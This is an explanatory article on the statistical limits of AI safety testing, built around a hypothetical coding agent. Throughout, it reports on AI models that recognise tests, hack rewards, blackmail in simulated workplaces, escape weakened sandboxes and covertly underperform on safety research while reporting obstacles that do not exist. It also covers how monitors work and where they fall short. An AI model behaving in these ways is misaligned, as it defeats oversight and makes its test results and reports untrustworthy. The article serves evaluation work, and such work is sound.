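Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical maximum. At that size, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, which is plenty for a harm that occurs once in 100 requests but far too few for the coding agent's limit.

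Setting r to one half makes the requirements somewhat larger than a smaller r would. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 46,049 clean tasks. It would take about 25,600 if "safe" meant a tenth of the unsafe rate, and about 23,000 if it meant no oversteps at all, so no choice of r reduces the number by more than half.

Kaur sets the target τ at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. A regulator who thinks release would be 100 times worse and starts from even odds needs τ = 0.01, and therefore 92,097 clean tasks at 1 in 10,000. If the regulator instead starts from odds of ten to one in favour of safety, 46,049 are enough. Because a prior belief can halve the number of tasks required, anyone who relies on one should have to justify it.

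Comparing the harm rates of two versions of a system takes more tests than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. Kaur calculates that if the old version's harm rate is 1 in 100, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new version's rate is half that. By the same method, if the old version of the coding agent oversteps in 1 in 10,000 tasks, showing that a new version does so half as often would take about 370,000 tasks for each. A developer who announces such an improvement after a few thousand tests is almost certainly reporting a chance result or describing a much more common kind of failure.

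Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur works for the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check it. The harm rates are a bigger weakness, because Kaur assumes them based on the few published estimates. The table therefore shows what a test could establish at a given harm rate, but not which rate a real system has.

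### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur argues that for common harms, clean trials can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, though people tend to assume the failure always matters more. The paper measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 trials and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, a clean result provides 3.8 bits and a single failure provides 2.8.

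This is correct, but it is less surprising because at that rate the single failure is also evidence of safety. An unsafe system would be expected to fail about five times in 520 trials, and a safe one two or three times. Most people have in mind a case where a clean result suggests safety and a single failure suggests danger. In such a case, with 520 trials, the clean result is the stronger evidence only in a narrow range of unsafe rates, from about 1 in 750 to about 1 in 375.

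The coding agent's limit, 1 in 10,000, is far below that range. At that limit, the clean result carries 0.04 bits of evidence and a single failure carries 0.96, about 26 times as much. The second figure understates the evidence from a failure, because Kaur's comparison allows for only two possible rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. An agent that oversteps once in 520 tasks may well have a much higher rate than either. One overstep in 520 tasks is about 15 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 500 as at 1 in 20,000. A company that sees one overstep in a short test should suspect that the agent oversteps far more often than its limit allows.

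A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of the harmful behaviour. If a harmful result has a 5 per cent chance of being a false alarm, confirming it multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by about 20. Kaur warns against comparing that figure with the weak ratio for a clean result, which concerns how often the system fails rather than whether it can.

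### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The table assumes a fixed list of prompts, each with a small chance of producing the harm. A skilled attacker can be much more likely to find a failure. To cover both cases, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q1, the probability that a whole attack campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0, the probability that it finds one in a safe system. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

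Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against the coding agent, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Someone who started from even odds would then put the chance that the agent is unsafe at 10 per cent. A fixed test would need about 44,000 clean tasks to move the odds that far at the company's limit. If the campaign succeeds, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, and the chance rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

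Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 85 per cent of safe ones. This could happen if the scorer counts reading any file outside the project as a violation. A failed attack then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe only from 50 to 40 per cent. Five failed attacks in a row provide less evidence than one failed attack in the better campaign. A successful attack raises the chance that the agent is unsafe only from 50 to 51 per cent. Yet a report that gave only the success rate against unsafe systems would show 90 per cent for both campaigns.

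The figures in these examples are invented. In practice, testers have to estimate q1 with positive controls and q0 with systems they have good reason to think safe. If an attack beats nine of ten unsafe systems and one of ten safe ones, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, and a failed attack gives a ratio of 0.11. But with such small samples, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.55 to nearly 1 for q1, and from nearly 0 to about 0.45 for q0. At the unfavourable end of both, the ratio is 0.8. Both rates are unlikely to be that unfavourable at once, but ten controls of each kind are too few to justify treating the ratio as 0.11. Kaur adds that if the real system behaves differently because it recognises the test, a q1 measured on the controls will be too high.

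A failed adversarial campaign also supports a narrower conclusion than a long clean run. It suggests that the agent lacks the kind of fault the controls had, but it doesn't measure how often the agent oversteps in ordinary work. The coding agent needs both tests because its threat model includes outside attackers and its limit is set as a rate of overstepping.

### Counting related trials as independent

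All of these formulas use the number of independent trials, which is often much smaller than the number reported. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires a new campaign, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

Fixed lists have a similar problem, because their authors usually write a modest number of templates and vary the wording. If an agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

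design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the company assembles its 30,000 tasks from 1,200 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the tasks are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. Restoring the original bound would take about 102,000 tasks of the same kind in total. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for the final figure.

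Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives a careful-looking number that doesn't show how often responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is fairly informative as a rate per prompt, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response from the card.

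Newer documents don't use a common unit either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results that several developers reported as zero or close to it. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, each challenge got between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on its complexity. None of these counts can go straight into the rule of three. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is worse, since it may not mean that there were no failures.

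Even fully independent trials put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of work they sampled. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical certificates for agents that work in many steps, but warns against using the certificates as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

### Why testing can't cover everything

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that no amount of testing can guarantee that a language model will always behave as intended. They borrow the argument from Symons and Horner, two writers on software, who called the problem the "path-complexity catastrophe". Each yes-or-no choice in a program can double the number of routes through it. Fifty such choices can produce more than a thousand trillion routes, and checking them all at a million per second would take about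 36 years. Ten more choices can raise that to over 36,000 years.

Testers therefore have to test a sample and predict the rest from the results. Spelda and Stritecky object that the prediction depends on assumptions about how errors are distributed, and that nobody can verify those assumptions without testing everything. They think the problem is worse for language models, since someone may have planted a hidden fault or the model may behave well only until its release.

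The argument works against guarantees, but it is weaker against a claim about a failure rate, because the rule of three makes no assumption about where the errors are. If the company draws its test tasks at random from the tasks the agent will receive, 30,000 clean results give the same upper bound on the failure rate whether the failures are spread across many kinds of task or concentrated in one unusual kind. The argument is strong again when the company can't draw such a sample, as when an attacker chooses the inputs or the agent's work changes.

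### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers met these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

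The usual reply was that engineers repair each fault they find and can predict future reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

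They made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly, which need far less testing time. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days.

The coding agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer. If a test task takes ten minutes and the company runs 100 copies at once, it can finish 30,000 tasks in about 50 hours, so testing time is no great obstacle for a limit of 1 in 10,000. It is harder to find 30,000 tasks that are really different and to score them all correctly. A limit of 1 in 10 million for irreversible actions would require 30 million clean tasks, which would take the same 100 copies almost six years. The company would have replaced the model long before then.

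Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they derived a simple formula. After a time t0 without failure, the probability of no failure in a further time t is

t0 / (t0 + t)

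A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. After 30,000 tasks without an overstep, the coding agent has an even chance of completing 30,000 more without one. The chance of at least one overstep in the following year's 365,000 tasks is 92 per cent, so a month without oversteps does not show that there will be none in the next year. The agent may still stay within the company's limit, which would allow about 36.

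Strong prior beliefs would make the forecast better, but they need their own support. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours must have believed roughly that before the test. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the eleventh will be reliable at 11 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

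They also point out that engineers can be more confident in tests of bridges than in tests of software. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so a test under a heavy load also covers lighter loads. Software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle a difficult input correctly and fail on an easier one.

Earlier test results also prove less after a repair, because fixing one fault may introduce another, and there is no limit to how bad the new one could be. If the coding agent oversteps on its 20,000th test task and the developer retrains it, the 19,999 clean tasks are evidence about the old version. A cautious developer would start counting again from zero.

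*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, but its accompanying guidance acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They asked how far the cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American traffic deaths ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8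 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND and two car-industry studies relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. The 8.8-billion-mile figure uses a Gaussian approximation, but it corresponds to 96 deaths, which is enough to make the approximation reasonable.

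Kalra and Paddock's less famous, more encouraging result is that a few million miles of perfect driving would be enough to show acceptable rates of crashes and injuries, which are much more common than deaths. A larger fleet would also shorten the test. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles would take about 46 days, but putting that many cars on the road is close to releasing the product. The coding agent's developer could likewise gather tens of millions of tasks quickly, but only from paying customers.

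### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The best reply to all this is that a clean result throws information away. Two tasks may both end without an overstep, although the agent had a 1 in 5 chance of overstepping in one and a 1 in a billion chance in the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. Their method has four steps:

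1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

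The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel. A developer can then use the worst 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 queries to estimate how bad the worst 1 in 100,000 will be.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all their combinations of model and sample size, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all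 the queries rather than just the worst.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by much more. Many of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues also predicted how often models given different instructions would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Those forecasts were closer, but the models were only answering multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

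The method relies on assumptions where data is missing. One is that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries, so the method doesn't cover an attacker who adapts or customers who find new uses for a model. Another is that the line stays straight beyond the sample, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. And because the method relies on ten queries, an unlucky sample can change the forecast considerably.

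It may not save the coding agent's testers much work either. Jones and colleagues did most of their experiments by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, which takes little computation. An agent can overstep in many different ways after dozens of steps, so the testers would have to run each task repeatedly and count how often it does. Running a thousand tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than three times what the rule of three requires. The method does reduce the number of different tasks that somebody has to write.

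*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the rate of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. The researchers adjust a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from that version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose an answer has a 1 in 10 chance from the unsafe version and 1 in 10,000 from the original. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of one, which gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answer. The paper reports estimates of harm at about this rate from 500 samples per query. The estimate can miss a way the original model fails if the unsafe version rarely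 fails that way.

The usefulness of such estimates to the company depends on whether they fall above or below the limit. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer over a whole deployment, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With errors that large, if the forecast for the coding agent were 1 in 20,000, there would still be a real chance that the true rate was above 1 in 10,000, and the company would need either a much lower forecast or a large direct test. A forecast of 1 in 100 would be reason enough to hold the agent back, even if it had not yet overstepped.

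## How a passing test can mislead

The calculations so far treat each clean task as a fair trial. Suppose the coding agent completes 30,000 test tasks without an overstep. The result still misleads if the tasks were easier than real work, the scorer missed some oversteps, or the agent recognised the test and behaved differently. Running more tasks of the same kind won't correct any of these faults.

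### Test cases unlike real use

Test writers tend to cover harms that they already know about and can score easily. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that anyone can run on different models. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of known risks, and two looked for failures that nobody had predicted. Only 72 came with a statement of which risks they left out. The review covers published benchmarks and weights them equally, so it is better evidence about the research literature than about what a particular developer runs before a release.

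Even a test that covers the right harms can have the wrong mix of cases. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In one benchmark Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones, so its failure rate was about seven times as high on sexual content. Sexual requests were also about 120 times as common in a public collection of real conversations. By the formula, the model would answer a forbidden self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a forbidden sexual one about once in 110. (The paper reports a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The calculation ignores severity, so it can't show which category deserves more attention.

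The instructions in a test affect its result as much as the tasks do. In a test called Siren, Anthropic gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models looked outside the sandbox, tried to get out or got out in 21 to 32 per cent of runs, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. If the coding agent's developer tested it with a page of explicit rules but the company's engineers give it one-line requests, the developer tested a different set-up from the one the engineers use. The remedy is to draw test tasks from the company's own records and run them with the instructions and permissions the agent will have in use.

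### Weak elicitation and short tests

A red team's result is only a lower bound on the worst a system might do, and weak elicitation can leave it far too low. A common sign of weak elicitation is that a modest change in method greatly changes the result. Cisco, a network equipment company, attacked 15 models first with single prompts and then with attacks that continued over several messages. Cybersecurity Dive reports that single prompts succeeded 2 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks 8 to 88 per cent. Cisco also found that switching on step-by-step reasoning in one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of the longer attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Newer models have replaced many of those in the study, but a buyer should still ask which settings a developer used in its tests.

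A model that rarely fails on single messages can still fail often over a long conversation. If it handles each message safely 95 per cent of the time, and the messages are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten messages is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Real messages aren't independent. An attacker can build on each answer, which makes failure more likely, while a model that has detected signs of an attack may refuse everything that follows.

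Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published on 13 November, criticises relying on single prompts. Its guidance is based on the company's experience of designing, running and reporting tests, not on a new experiment. Business Standard describes its example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, so that each message responds to the last answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible because one harmful answer may be all the user needs. But longer conversations produce more failures under it, so two scores are comparable only if the conversations were about equally long.

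Long tasks cause the same problem for agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that the tests run before staff got access had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. If the coding agent will sometimes work overnight, a test of ten-minute tasks leaves out many of its opportunities to overstep.

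### Familiar questions and weak scorers

A model's test score may rise without much change in how the model behaves elsewhere. This can happen when its training text, collected across the internet, includes public test items and discussions of the right answers. A developer can cause a milder form of the problem by training the model on examples similar to a test it failed. Testers can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and seeing whether the score holds.

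Anthropic's work on blackmail shows why it is worth testing models on new scenarios. Its researchers had found that leading models would resort to blackmail in some simulated workplaces. Later Claude models did substantially better on the original scenarios, but Anthropic again reported concerning behaviour when researchers explored a wide range of new simulated settings. A good score on the original scenarios was therefore not enough to show that the models were safe. This doesn't prove that the earlier improvement was limited to those scenarios, because the new settings may have been harder.

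Reward hacking is a different fault, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring without doing the task. Gray Swan measured this in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, gives rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A coding agent that does this might delete the log entries the scorer uses to count violations, and would then look better than an honest agent. Testers should keep the log and the scorer where the agent can't change them, and check a sample of clean results by hand.

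A model can also do well on a badly chosen measure without exploiting anything. The simplest case is the refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of suicide and self-harm, where it considers turning away someone in crisis a failure in itself. In biology and cybersecurity, too, many legitimate questions resemble harmful ones. Anthropic therefore recommends counting both the harmful requests a model helps with and the harmless ones it refuses.

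Many benchmarks also omit severity. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

Many developers now use another AI model to judge the answers. Business Standard lists weaknesses that Anthropic found in such judges: they can miss harmful details and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A judge may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human experts shows how often this happens.

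### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can arise without anyone intending it. As OpenAI trained its o3 and later models to be more capable, it found that they reasoned more about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen. This reasoning, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

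The cues that reveal a test are often ordinary mistakes by testers, such as a tool that gives inconsistent answers, data that looks invented, or an obstacle with no apparent purpose except to tempt the model. Models notice more of these cues as they improve, so OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which give very different rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation was a test, searched the written reasoning for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and searched it for metagaming.

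| Where the conversations came from | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public test of coding ability | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

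The model could identify almost every conventional test when asked, often from obvious features of the format. That doesn't mean it was considering whether a task was a test while working on it. The written reasoning is better evidence of that, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the figures in the last two columns may be too low.

Newer models appear to be more aware that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), a safety report published with the model, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This makes the model's 0.8 per cent rate of reward hacking harder to interpret, because it may cheat less than its rivals or may notice more often that it is being tested.

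The possible effect on the coding agent's test is large. Suppose the agent recognises a share, a, of the test tasks and never oversteps in those, though it might in real work. Then only the unrecognised tasks provide evidence. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in use becomes

3 / [(1 − a) × n]

If the agent recognises 80 per cent of 30,000 tasks as tests, the upper bound on how often it oversteps rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If it recognises 99 per cent, the bound is 1 in 100. Even these bounds may be too low, because the agent is probably most likely to recognise the tasks that tempt it to overstep, which are the ones the testers most need.

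### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

The formula assumes, as most people fear, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's own comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a difference in the opposite direction. It studied six models on a test called Respecting Warnings, in which an agent should heed a warning it meets during a task, and compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

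All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real-use cases.

The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have made the difference. Overall, the models heeded the warning in 46.1 per cent of attempts. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes sense, since an agent that thinks an attacker planted the warning has a good reason to ignore it.

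These figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because harder cases might have led to both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This is fairly strong evidence that the guess matters. The size of the gap is less certain, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

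OpenAI also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, probably because a general tendency to heed warnings affects both results, even when wrong guesses lower the test score. But the test ranks models only roughly, since the gap between test and real use was much larger for some models than for others. If model A heeds warnings in 50 per cent of test cases and model B in 60 per cent, but their rates in real use are 37 and 10 points higher, then A heeds 87 per cent of real warnings and B only 70 per cent. A company could reasonably use such a test to notice that a new version is much worse than the last one. It shouldn't treat the score as the rate to expect in real use, or choose one model over another because it scored a few points higher.

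Because awareness of being tested does not always improve behaviour, testers cannot correct for it by adding a safety margin to every result. The true rate may be better than the measured one for some tests and worse for others, so developers have to compare each kind of test with real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it more realistic. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a random sample, the counts served as forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release, and OpenAI could later check those forecasts against what happened. The research used about 1.3 million conversations from four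 releases.

The table above shows that replayed conversations aroused about as little suspicion as real ones. They also predicted changes between releases better than OpenAI's usual test, which was made of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The usual test was right in 7, about what chance would give. This result suggests that difficult prompts, though useful for finding failures, are a poor guide to how common the failures will be.

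A stronger baseline was to assume that the new model would behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Replay did well mainly where behaviour had changed, but that is when a developer most needs a forecast.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the replay software and the real service, most of which they say they have since removed. As with the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, an error that large could hide the fact that the coding agent exceeds its limit.

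Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots. If the new agent runs a different command from the old one, the record doesn't contain the result, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers had another model simulate the missing results. They then showed a model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past results from similar commands and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice the difference.

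Replay covers only what people did with the previous model, so it can miss new kinds of use and new attacks. Williams and colleagues also point out that a million conversations will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers keep the records private, so outsiders have to use other data. Forecasts from an older public collection of conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An outside tester could therefore get a rough estimate from public data, at least for chatbots.

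### Deliberate underperformance

Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help design a weapon. A low score counts as a pass, so a model can pass by not trying. Researchers call this sandbagging. A model might do it to avoid restrictions, or because its training has made it reluctant to do the task.

OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra. When the model worked on safety research, OpenAI's researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and 16 per cent for the capabilities tasks, according to the OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.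 Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that this was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. That would be less alarming than a plan to sabotage safety research, but tests of dangerous abilities look more suspicious than almost any other work, so a model with this habit would probably underperform on them too.

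Comparing matched tasks is a good way to detect deliberate underperformance because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Testers can give a model a harmless task that needs the same skill as the dangerous one and investigate if the scores differ. They can also briefly train the model on correct solutions, since a sudden large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. As a positive control, they can train a version to underperform on purpose and check that their methods catch it. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* takes a more direct approach by simulating work inside an AI company to see how models behave when they assist with safety research.

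None of these methods is conclusive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and more evaluation awareness than the company believes.

### Questions for a claim that a model "passed"

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the testers measured and what claims that supports. For a published claim that a model passed, a reviewer can break this down as follows:

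1. Did the testers use the version, instructions, tools and settings that customers will get?
2. Where did the test cases come from, and which kinds of real use do they leave out?
3. How hard did the testers try, and did they include long conversations or tasks?
4. Could the model have trained on these items or similar ones, and does its score hold on new ones?
5. What counted as a failure, and how often does the scorer agree with human experts?
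6. Did the same test catch a model known to have the fault?
7. How often did the model recognise the test, and has anyone compared the result with real use?
8. If a low score counted as a pass, how did the testers rule out underperformance?
9. How many independent trials were there, and what failure rate do they rule out?

The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, illustrates how a high score can mislead. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a measure of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. But four of its five parts are public tests, which models may have seen in training. The fifth tries common attack techniques, and a more inventive attacker might still succeed against a model that resists them. For the company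 buying the coding agent, the most important limitation is what the index measures. A high score would be some evidence that the model is hard to talk into giving harmful answers, but very little evidence that it will stay out of the payroll folder.

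## Safeguards, stopping rules and the safety case

Even after good tests, the coding agent may overstep. Safety structures can make an overstep impossible, block it as it happens or limit the damage. They also include a plan for what people will do when the agent goes wrong.

### From permissions to incident reports

The first protection is to withhold access. An agent can't delete a database it can't open, however badly it behaves. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its current task requires. The company could give the coding agent a password that opens one project and expires when the task ends. Some tasks will then stall, and a busy engineer may be tempted to hand over an administrator's password, which removes the protection from every later task as well.

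Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it misuses its access. Developers run models in sandboxes during training and tests so that code the models write can't affect other computers. Isolation matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, because testers often switch off other safeguards to see the most a model can do.

A monitor checks the agent's actions while it works, and often its written reasoning too, as long as that reasoning remains a fair guide to what the model does. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Suppose the coding agent does 1,000 tasks a day and attempts one unauthorised action a day, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these attempts but also flags 1 per cent of harmless tasks. The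 engineers will see about eleven false alarms for every real one, and may well start dismissing alarms without reading them.

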